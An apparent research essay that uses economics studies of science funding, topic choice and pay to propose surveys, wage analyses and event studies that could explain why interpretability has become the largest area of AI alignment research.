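In *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams used differences in the length of cancer trials to study whether firms prefer research that pays off sooner. A company with a new cancer drug often has to follow patients until it can tell whether the drug lengthens their lives. Patients with late-stage cancer usually die sooner, so those trials are shorter. A trial of a treatment for early-stage cancer, or of a way to prevent cancer, can take many years.

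They compiled new data on cancer research and found several kinds of evidence that private investment is distorted away from long projects. They think the value of the life-years at stake is large. In *Pharma companies 'underinvest' in long-term cancer research, study finds*, Williams told the trade publication Manufacturing Chemist that drugs that can be completed quickly get more investment than those that take longer.

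Budish and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Managers may care too little about distant profits. The patent system could also produce the same pattern, even if managers were perfectly patient, because a patent lasts for a fixed time. Suppose a firm gets a 20-year patent just before its trials begin. If the trials take five years, the firm has 15 years in which nobody else can sell the drug. If they take 15 years, it has only five and may drop the drug, even if more patients would have benefited.

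Early and late cancers differ in more than the length of their trials, which weakens this comparison. Patients close to death need treatment more urgently and may accept a riskier drug, so firms have another reason to work on late-stage treatments. A more convincing study would compare cancers at the same stage, some with an accepted early sign that a drug is working and others without one.

Both causes could operate in alignment research. A student may choose interpretability because she is impatient for results, or because her mentoring programme lasts three months and she has to show something at the end. Longer contracts would move her towards slower problems only if the deadline was the cause. Researchers could test this part of the tractability explanation by comparing the topics chosen by people on short and long contracts. Someone would need to estimate beforehand how long each project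 would take to produce a first result. If people with five years of secure funding chose interpretability as often as people on short contracts, deadlines would explain little of its popularity.

Budish and colleagues also examine three policies that might reduce the distortion: early measures other than death, targeted subsidies, and changes to patents. The early measures resemble the proxy tasks that Google DeepMind's interpretability team now uses, and they carry a similar risk, since a drug can shrink a tumour without helping the patient live longer. It would still be useful to study what happens when a slow area gains an accepted measure, because the tractability explanation predicts that researchers would soon move into that area.

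### One good option can hide a better one

Wentworth blames the streetlight effect for much of the poor work in interpretability. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) studies a more specific version, in which data about an attractive but second-best project stop researchers from finding the best one.

An invented example shows how this can happen to sensible people. Three projects are worth 100, 60 and 10 points, but nobody knows which is which. Several researchers each choose one project per round for two rounds. Any number can choose the same project, and everyone sees the results.

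Suppose the researchers learn at the start which project is worth 60 points. Trying one of the others earns 55 on average but also reveals which project is worth 100. A researcher on her own should explore, because she can expect 155 points over the two rounds instead of 120. In a group, she does better if she takes the safe 60 while a colleague explores, since that gives her 160. If everybody reasons this way, nobody explores and they all end up with 120. If they had instead learned which project was worth 10, they would all have tried something else and found the best project straight away.

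In December 2024, Hoelzemann and colleagues ran a preregistered online experiment. When they revealed the value of an enticing project, participants earned less and made fewer breakthroughs, because more of them left the exploring to others.

Hoelzemann and colleagues then looked for the effect in research on the genetics of disease. Scientists first collected data on human genes that have a counterpart in laboratory mice, because those genes are cheaper to study. Some diseases therefore had early data for a reason that had little to do with where the best treatments would be found. Diseases with early evidence of a promising gene were 16 percentage points less likely to yield a breakthrough than diseases where the early efforts had failed. Competition between researchers reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

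The genetic result depends on mice affecting breakthroughs only through the data. This may not be quite true, since the genes that mice and humans share could also be the ones that matter most to basic biology. The experiment doesn't have this problem, but its participants chose between projects with known rules, which is much simpler than choosing a research career.

Unlike the other methods, this approach could measure whether a popular topic holds a field back as well as why it is popular. In interpretability, the enticing project might be induction heads or sparse autoencoders, which both gave encouraging early results. A test would need early successes that came partly by luck, for example because a company happened to release free tools for one model but not another. It would also need a record of what researchers tried and abandoned, which would be hard to get because they publish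 few negative results.

### After a leader's death

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin examined what happened to the fields of 452 academic life scientists who died prematurely. Eminent scientists usually stay in a field while it is doing well, so their influence is hard to separate from the field's own prospects. Early deaths help separate the two because they normally have nothing to do with how promising the research was.

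After a star scientist's death, former collaborators published far fewer papers in the field, while other researchers published more. In the 2015 working paper, Azoulay and colleagues put the average increase at 8.6%. The additional papers were unusually likely to be highly cited, and many came from scientists new to the field. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long".

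The newcomers entered only subfields that were less hostile to outside ideas, and stayed away where intellectual, social or resource barriers were high. So a leader's death may change little if the leader's colleagues still control the field.

A scientist's death removes a mentor, a collaborator and a possible gatekeeper at the same time, so it is hard to know which role mattered most. These scientists were also eminent in established fields, whereas the founder explanation is about how a new area starts to grow. A founder who attracts the first hundred researchers might deter others only much later.

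The results still suggest that a study of interpretability's founders should count their collaborators and former students separately from other researchers. If Olah and Nanda built the area by attracting people, the first group should do less interpretability when either founder stops working on it. Other researchers might do more, particularly the language researchers who were working in the area first. A study that counted only the first group would exaggerate how much the founders enlarged the area.

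Such data could also come from living leaders who change employers, go on leave or take up management. Job changes are the most common of these events but the least useful, because a leader may leave when the research is going badly. A departure caused by illness or a refused visa would be less likely to depend on how the research was going. Interpretability has too few leaders to provide many such events, so a study would have to include other areas of alignment and compare each area that lost a leader with similar areas whose leaders stayed.

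### The penalty for moving

Scientists who do change topic tend to have less success with their new work. *The pivot penalty in research*, by Hill, Yin and colleagues, was published in Nature and analysed 25.8 million papers published from 1970 to 2015 and 1.7 million US patents granted from 1985 to 2015, according to Nature Asia (2025). The further researchers moved from their earlier work, the harder they found it to publish the new paper and the fewer citations it received. The new paper was also less likely to be among the 5% most cited. The pattern for patents was similar.

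The COVID-19 pandemic provided a partial test because it gave scientists in many fields a strong reason to change topic at the same time. Papers on COVID-19 generally had a large impact, since so many people wanted the information, but the impact was markedly lower for researchers whose previous work was less related to the disease. An urgent problem can evidently attract researchers despite this disadvantage, but it doesn't give them expertise in the new topic.

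This pattern doesn't prove that moving causes worse work. Researchers may be more likely to change topic when their old research is going badly, and they might have done worse whether or not they moved. Citations may also depend on reputation, which a newcomer lacks even if the paper is excellent. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous referee of an earlier draft praised the data but raised other explanations, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. The referee also thought the draft paid too little attention to the benefits of moving.

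A pivot penalty in alignment would make it harder to test the merit explanation by checking whether people leave interpretability when the evidence for it gets worse. An experienced researcher who has lost confidence in the area may sensibly stay because she would be less productive in a new one. Suppose she thinks scalable oversight is 20% more valuable per unit of good work, but expects to do only 70% as much of it in the first few years. Her work in those years would be worth 84% as much if she moved (1.2 × 0.7), so she should stay unless she expects to make up the loss later.

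Measuring the penalty would require following alignment researchers who changed area and comparing their new work with that of similar researchers who stayed. Citations would be a poor measure because they partly reflect how popular each area is. Blind ratings by experts would be better, though expensive.

Studying newcomers is an easier way to avoid the problem, because they have little to lose by choosing another area. If the disappointing results with sparse autoencoders in 2025 changed researchers' minds about interpretability, the change should appear first in applications from people choosing their first topic. Applicants would have to rank their preferences, because applying to every mentor in a programme reveals very little about which area someone prefers.

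## Which studies would tell the explanations apart?

Research areas with quick feedback also tend to be useful to companies, so comparing the sizes of a few areas can't show which advantage attracted researchers. Adding more areas helps less than one might expect.

### Why comparing areas isn't enough

Suppose a researcher scores each area for its appeal:

appeal = b₁ × tractability + b₂ × expected spillover + b₃ × career value + b₄ × perceived merit + b₅ × familiarity + chance

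The weights b₁ to b₅ measure how much each factor matters to her. Chance covers everything else, such as which supervisor had a free place. She picks the area with the highest total. If many researchers choose this way, and chance follows the distribution assumed in standard logit models, the gap in average appeal between two areas is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their sizes. Interpretability has 657 conference papers and scalable oversight has 164, so the factors have to account for a gap of 1.4. The gap between interpretability and agent foundations, which has 27 papers, is 3.2.

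Someone could rate the 17 conference areas on each factor and estimate the weights with a regression. But if two factors have a correlation of r, the variance of each estimated weight is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be if they were unrelated, or about 2.8 times for a correlation of 0.8. The regression can estimate the weight on spillover only from areas that are more or less useful to companies than their tractability would suggest, and there are few of those.

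Suppose tractability and spillover matter equally and together explain half the variation in the logarithm of size. On a standardised scale, each has a true weight of 0.37. With 17 areas, the 95% interval around a typical estimate would run from about −0.30 to 1.05, so the data would be consistent with spillover having no effect or almost three times its true effect. Matching the precision that 17 areas would give if the two factors were unrelated would take more than 40 areas, and nobody divides alignment that finely. Including the other three factors would widen the interval further.

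An area's popularity also affects its ratings. A large area gets courses, free software and job adverts, which make it more familiar and better for careers. A regression could then attribute the area's growth to career benefits when something else started it.

### A choice experiment

A survey can separate the factors by describing invented projects in which they vary independently. In the usual version, each person sees two projects side by side and picks one, then does the same with several more pairs. The method, called conjoint analysis, comes from marketing. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, report that people use it in about 14,000 surveys a year. A pair for alignment researchers could look like this:

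| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| First clear result | Within a month | After about a year |
| Use to AI companies | None expected | May make training cheaper |
| Who values the skills | Mostly safety organisations | Most AI employers |
| Experts' rating for reducing risk | 5 out of 10 | 7 out of 10 |
| Methods | Ones you have used | New to you |
| Yearly pay | $140,000 | $160,000 |

Someone who picks A might be impatient, or might want to keep using familiar methods. One choice can't show which, but a computer sets every line at random, so over thousands of choices the quick projects are no more familiar or better paid than the slow ones. The estimating equation is the appeal model applied to differences:

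ln[P(A) / P(B)] = b₁ΔT + b₂ΔS + b₃ΔC + b₄ΔM + b₅ΔF + b₆ΔW

P(A) is the probability of choosing project A. Each Δ is A's value minus B's for tractability, spillover, career value, merit, familiarity or pay (W, for wage). Including pay lets us convert the other weights into dollars. If usefulness to companies has a weight of 0.2 and an extra $10,000 a year has a weight of 0.1, usefulness is worth $20,000 a year to the average respondent.

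The descriptions shouldn't name the research area at first. A second set of respondents could see the same pairs with randomly assigned labels, such as "interpretability" or "scalable oversight". If a label alone makes a project more popular, something other than the area's ordinary features attracts people to it, perhaps its founders or its reputation.

Grant-makers would see the same projects, with the cost to the funder instead of pay. Managers at AI companies should also take part, because the spillover explanation is about what they expect, and a researcher who dislikes commercial work may still work in the areas where managers post jobs. The managers' version needs an extra line saying whether the company can publicise the result, to show whether they want better models or a better reputation.

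The weights would show what attracts people to projects in general. To explain the size of the interpretability field, researchers would also need to rate real projects in each area. Suppose getting a first result within a month rather than after a year adds 0.6 to a project's appeal, and interpretability projects typically have that advantage over scalable oversight projects. Quick feedback would then account for 0.6 of the 1.4 gap, or 43%.

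In a close precedent, *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), Myers and Tham offered American professors hypothetical grants of $100,000 to $2 million, lasting two to ten years, and asked how the money would change their research. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but not those without tenure. Changing a grant's size or length by a realistic 15% to 30% moved the probability of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. They concluded that grant design affects who seeks the money more than what recipients do with it. If alignment is similar, a funder who wants more theory should look for theorists rather than expect longer grants to turn interpretability researchers into them.

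### How many people would it need?

A popular rule of thumb puts the minimum number of respondents at 500c/(t × a), where c is the largest number of values any one line can take, t is the number of choices each person makes and a is the number of options in each choice. *Optimizing the design of a contraceptive microarray patch* used it for a survey of women in India and Nigeria that had up to three values per line, ten choices per person and two options per choice, which gives 75 people per group. One of the rule's creators recommends at least doubling the result, so an alignment survey with the same design would need at least 150 people per group.

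Such rules are rough. The review *Methodology to derive preference for health screening programmes using discrete choice experiments* found sample sizes ranging from 46 to 4,000. *The value of social interactions and incentives*, a study of contact tracing in Singapore, used pilot data to calculate a minimum sample size of 1,481.

Suppose that, other things being equal, researchers choose the commercially useful project 55% of the time. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting this preference, which matters most here, a study needs about 780 pairs of projects that differ in usefulness. If half the pairs differ in this way and each person answers ten, about 156 people are enough. The doubled rule gives a similar number, but the two results differ once careless answers are taken into account.

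But people answer these surveys inconsistently. When Clayton and colleagues showed respondents the same pair twice within moments, they chose the same option only about 75% of the time. If the errors are random, about 15% of answers are the opposite of what the person prefers, and a real 55% preference shows up as 53.5%. Detecting that takes twice as many people, or a little over 300 for each group that needs its own estimate. Repeating one pair for each respondent would measure the inconsistency, and Clayton and colleagues give a method for correcting for it.

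Surveying 300 researchers is possible but laborious. Myers and Tham emailed 131,672 people, and 4,388 (3.33%) completed the survey. At that rate, getting 300 responses would take about 9,000 invitations. AI safety organisations have only a few hundred full-time staff, so the survey would have to include researchers who publish conference papers. Reminders and rewards raise the response rate. About 1.9% of professors who got neither completed the survey, compared with about 4.5% of those who got two reminders and both rewards. Because Myers and Tham assigned these at random, they could also estimate how reluctant respondents differ from eager ones and correct for the difference. Alignment researchers might be more willing to answer questions about their own field, but those with a grievance about interpretability might be the most willing.

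Applicants to training programmes would be more convenient to survey. MATS (2026) says about 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort. It should survey them after telling them whether they have a place, because otherwise they will give the answers they think mentors want. MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching* describes how applicants can say early on which mentors interest them and later apply to particular ones, so their hypothetical choices can usefully be checked against their applications. If applicants' answers in the experiment don't predict which mentors they apply to, those answers probably don't predict their careers either.

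Grant-makers are the hardest group to survey, because fewer than a hundred people may regularly decide on alignment grants. *What influences emergency general surgeons' treatment preferences for patients requiring nutritional support?* says samples of a little over 100 are typically adequate, but it could draw on 4,889 surgeons. A survey of grant-makers would describe a few particular people, and interviews about their past decisions might reveal more.

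### Would people admit to commercial motives?

Someone who joined the field to reduce risk may not want to admit that she likes a project because it could make training cheaper. Conjoint surveys reduce this problem in two ways, according to an early draft by Horiuchi, Markovich and Yamamoto (2018). When six lines change at once, people may not notice that one is sensitive. If they do, they can tell themselves that they chose the project for another reason, such as the pay.

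The draft also includes a method for measuring how much people hide, which would work for alignment too. One group would see pairs of projects that differ only in usefulness to companies, and a second would see pairs in which everything varies. Two more groups would do the same with a harmless feature, such as office location, in place of usefulness. Any feature gets more attention when nothing else differs, and these two groups would provide a measure of that effect. If respondents avoid commercially useful projects mainly when usefulness is the only difference, and their response to office location doesn't change in the same way, they are probably protecting their image. The draft tested this method on shoppers, with eco-friendly materials in shoes as the sensitive feature and gel cushioning as the harmless one.

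The published version of *Does Conjoint Analysis Mitigate Social Desirability Bias?* (Horiuchi, Markovich and Yamamoto, 2022) estimated that varying all the attributes at once could remove a bias about two-thirds as large as the effect being measured. Horiuchi and colleagues call this estimate exploratory, and it depended somewhat on the statistical model. They asked about the environment and candidates for Congress, topics where the respondent's own job isn't at stake.

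An older method is to ask people only how many statements on a list are true of them. Half of the respondents see three harmless statements, and the others see the same three plus "I chose my area partly because it could help build stronger models". If the averages are 1.40 and 1.75, the added statement is true of about 35% of people, and nobody has had to admit it. But with 150 people in each half and a typical spread of answers, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Social Desirability Atlas* that common remedies like these can also confuse people or draw attention to the sensitive item.

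Managers who have to defend a budget may instead exaggerate how useful interpretability is to the company. It would therefore be better to ask about future projects than past ones, and to promise that employers won't see the answers.

### The wage test

Data on pay and job applications record what people did, so they avoid some of these problems. If interpretability is growing because companies want more researchers, employers will compete for them, and pay should rise relative to other safety areas. If it is growing because more researchers want to work in it, applicants per post should rise and relative pay should fall, because employers can fill posts without offering more.

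Employers' demand for interpretability researchers and researchers' interest in the work can both rise at once, and pay then shows only which rose more. Pay and employment data together allow a rough estimate of each. Suppose a 1% rise in relative pay attracts 1% more researchers and makes employers want 1% fewer. Suppose also that employment in interpretability grows 20% relative to other areas, while its relative pay falls 5%. Had relative pay stayed the same, employers would have wanted 15% more researchers, and 25% more researchers would have wanted the work. Researchers' interest therefore contributed more to the growth than employers' demand did. This result depends on the two assumed responses to pay, which nobody has measured for alignment.

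Rising pay would fit both the spillover explanation and the reputation explanation, since a company that wants interpretability for its reputation also has to pay for it. Falling pay would fit the explanations based on tractability, careers and founders about equally well. Other studies would therefore have to distinguish between the explanations within each group. The best comparison is with pay in robustness and evaluations, where the work takes similar skills, because it would keep changes in pay for machine learning engineers in general from distorting the result.

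MATS can supply part of the data. It offered fellows a $15,000 stipend in summer 2026, and if the stipend doesn't vary by area, extra interest in an area can only increase the number of applicants per place. *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* reports that interpretability mentors put 6.8% of their applicants on their lists that summer, or about one in 15, while mentors in dangerous-capability evaluations listed 8.6%, or about one in 12. One summer's figures can't show whether competition for interpretability places has grown. MATS has application data for five cohorts, but summer 2026 was the first with a central review, so a jump that year could come from the new procedure.

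For jobs, researchers could collect archived adverts that state a pay range, and ask employers how many people applied. Large companies often use the same pay bands for every research team, which would hide a change in demand. At those companies, the number of posts, speed of hiring and size of signing bonuses would be more informative than salaries. A survey of researchers could add the shares and bonuses that adverts omit. When Myers and Tham compared professors' stated salaries with public records, the correlation was about 0.75, and about a quarter of the answers were wrong by 30% or more. Averages over a few hundred people could still reveal a moderate change.

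Headcounts for the calculation are harder to get. Arb Research's estimated range for interpretability is so wide that the area could grow by half and still fall within it. Counting named people on company websites every six months would be slower but more reliable.

### Four events to study

A before-and-after study compares the change in interpretability with the change in similar research areas that the event didn't affect. If applications to interpretability rise by 30% and applications to the other areas rise by 20%, the estimated effect of the event is 10 percentage points. This works only if interpretability and the other areas were growing at similar rates beforehand.

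One study could test whether free tools bring new researchers into interpretability. In 2024 Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave outsiders early access to sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. The study would compare research on Gemma 2 with research on open models of similar size that had no free autoencoders at the time. If tractability explains interpretability's popularity, people new to the area should begin publishing on Gemma 2, and the whole area should grow. If founders and training explain it, this should happen mainly where a course or mentor taught the tools. If careers explain it, the area should grow only if employers started asking for experience with autoencoders. If spillover, reputation or merit explains it, the free tools should mostly move existing researchers from one model to another, leaving the total about the same.

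A study could use the negative results of 2025, when sparse autoencoders lost to simple probes. It could compare researchers who relied on autoencoders, and so had the most reason to reconsider, with interpretability researchers who used other methods. It could also compare newcomers to interpretability with newcomers to evaluations. The merit explanation predicts that newcomers would choose other areas, while the tractability and career explanations predict that people would change methods but stay in the field. If founders matter, people close to Google DeepMind's team should have reacted before others who could read the same results. The spillover explanation predicts fewer company jobs only if managers had hoped to put autoencoders into products. The reputation explanation predicts little change while outsiders still admired the work.

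On 1 December 2025, Neel Nanda announced his team's change of direction in a post that Yogesh quotes in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* called on researchers in companies and universities to make the same change. A study could compare how people Nanda taught and interpretability researchers with other mentors responded. If founders shape the field, his former students should follow first, but if merit does, anyone persuaded by the argument should follow, whoever taught them. The tractability explanation predicts that researchers would adopt the new approach where it gives clearer feedback, while the career explanation predicts that they would wait for employers to ask for it. Under the spillover and reputation explanations, companies have no reason to change their hiring just because one team changed its methods.

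The team says it had been changing direction over the previous year, so the date doesn't mark a sudden change. Its collaborators would have known well before December, so the study should use an earlier start date for them. It should also sort projects by method rather than by team name.

A study of Goodfire's $150 million funding in February 2026 could compare interpretability with start-ups in other areas of AI safety and with other safety teams at AI companies. If the spillover explanation is right, rival companies should respond by hiring more interpretability researchers, paying them more, and assigning them to work on training. The career explanation predicts more applicants, but only after pay or vacancies rise. A company concerned with its reputation might publicise its existing interpretability work more. The explanations based on tractability, founders and merit predict almost no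 change, since the funding didn't make the problems easier or more important.

Two things make this event hard to interpret. Goodfire published its essay on intentional design on 5 February, the same day as the funding, so a company that then started hiring could have been responding to either. The funding also came only nine weeks after the pivot, which may have pushed people the other way. Monthly data on job adverts might separate the effects of the funding from those of the pivot, because the funding should affect companies' vacancies first and the pivot should affect what researchers work on. Conference papers appear too slowly to separate them.

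Any study that treats interpretability as a single case also faces a statistical limit. A common test pretends that the event happened in each of the other 16 areas and measures how often the change is as large as the one in interpretability. Even if interpretability changed the most, an area picked at random would have a one in 17 chance, or 5.9%, of ranking first, so the result could never pass the usual 5% threshold. Comparing hundreds of individual researchers avoids this limit, provided that the groups differ in how strongly the event affected them.

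### Citations and later careers

A study could test for spillover by starting from the methods used in leading open models and tracing the papers behind each one. This is better than starting from interpretability papers and looking for successes, because it gives every other source of ideas the same chance to appear. Readers who don't know the study's purpose would then judge whether the cited finding inspired the method or was only mentioned in the introduction.

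Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) have already done something similar for language research in *From Insights to Actions*. They built a citation network of 185,384 papers, used automatic labels to identify citations that strongly influenced the citing paper, and surveyed 138 researchers. Over 33% of the papers from outside interpretability that were strongly influenced by one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers proposed new methods. But 28 of the 50 most-cited papers from outside interpretability showed no strong influence from any interpretability work. Most survey respondents thought progress would have been slower without interpretability, but not impossible, and 31% called it unimportant for engineering large language models. Respondents who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than others did.

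These figures can't settle the dispute about alignment, because Mosbach and colleagues define interpretability and analysis broadly enough to include studies of models' behaviour and limitations. For example, some papers that introduce methods for reducing bias cite datasets of stereotypes, which contain no information about a model's internals. The main citation count starts from two natural language processing conferences, so it misses much of the work published at machine learning conferences, on company websites and on forums. The program that sorted papers by topic was right 78% to 88% of the time when tested on interpretability, so a new study would need people to check the important cases.

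A citation study can provide evidence about motives if it also records when companies adopted a method and when their teams grew. Suppose several leading models start using a method inspired by interpretability. If the spillover explanation is right, companies that noticed should then expand their interpretability teams more than their other safety teams. If the interpretability teams had grown years earlier and didn't grow in response to the success, managers were probably funding them for another reason.

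Alumni's later careers could help test the career explanation. MATS says that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. If the rest include far more former interpretability fellows than fellows from other areas, and most of those interpretability fellows became ordinary machine learning engineers, that would support the career explanation. But the same pattern would appear if people who already loved engineering chose interpretability and later left it, even if the work taught them nothing.

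The fairest comparison is among applicants whom both an interpretability mentor and a mentor in another area wanted. Each could easily have joined either mentor, so later differences between the two groups are more likely to come from the placement. If the groups were still working in different areas years later, that would favour the founder and training explanations over the career explanation. MATS would have to share its mentors' private lists of the applicants they wanted, with names removed.

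Detecting a difference between 20% and 30% leaving safety work requires about 290 people in each group. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* puts each cohort at about 120 fellows, and only some of them had offers in two areas. Several programmes would have to pool their records for years and agree on whether a job on a safety team at an AI company counts as leaving.

### What each result would mean

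In the table, a plus means the explanation makes the observation more likely, a minus means less likely, and a zero means it makes little difference.

| Observation | Spillover | Tractability | Careers | Founders and training | Reputation | Merit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative pay rises as interpretability grows | + | − | − | − | + | 0 |
| Free tools bring new people into the area | 0 | + | 0 | + | 0 | 0 |
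| Newcomers turn away after the 2025 negative results | 0 | − | − | 0 | 0 | + |
| Nanda's former students follow the pivot first | 0 | 0 | 0 | + | 0 | 0 |
| Managers choose projects that may help training | + | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Managers choose projects they can publicise | − | 0 | 0 | 0 | + | 0 |
| Interpretability trainees more often become ordinary engineers | 0 | 0 | + | − | 0 | − |

The merit explanation has a zero for pay because the belief that interpretability is the best area could raise or lower pay, depending on who holds it. Funders who believe this raise pay by competing for researchers, while researchers who believe it lower pay by competing for jobs.

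The signs don't show how far a result should change anyone's mind. Judging that requires an estimate of how likely the result would be under each explanation. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a reader believes there is a 25% chance that spillover is the largest cause of interpretability's growth, a 35% chance that tractability is, and a 40% chance that one of the other four is. A wage study then finds that applicants per post have risen and relative pay has fallen. Before the study, she had put the probability of this result at 20% if spillover is the largest cause, 60% if tractability is, and 45% if one of the other four is.

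Bayes' rule multiplies each starting belief by the matching probability, then rescales the products to add up to 100%:

| Largest cause | Before | Probability of the result | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spillover | 25% | 20% | 0.05 | 11% |
| Tractability | 35% | 60% | 0.21 | 48% |
| Another explanation | 40% | 45% | 0.18 | 41% |

Spillover loses more than half its probability, but the combined probability of the other four explanations hardly changes, because the wage test isn't good at separating them from tractability. The conclusion also depends on the assumption that the result had a 20% chance under spillover. A critic might argue that companies could want interpretability for its spillover and still hold pay down, because so many students are eager to join. If the result had a 40% chance under spillover, spillover's final probability would be 20%, not 11%. Applying the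 rule again to a second study of applications to the same programmes, as if it were independent, would be a mistake because a year of high enthusiasm at MATS would affect both studies.
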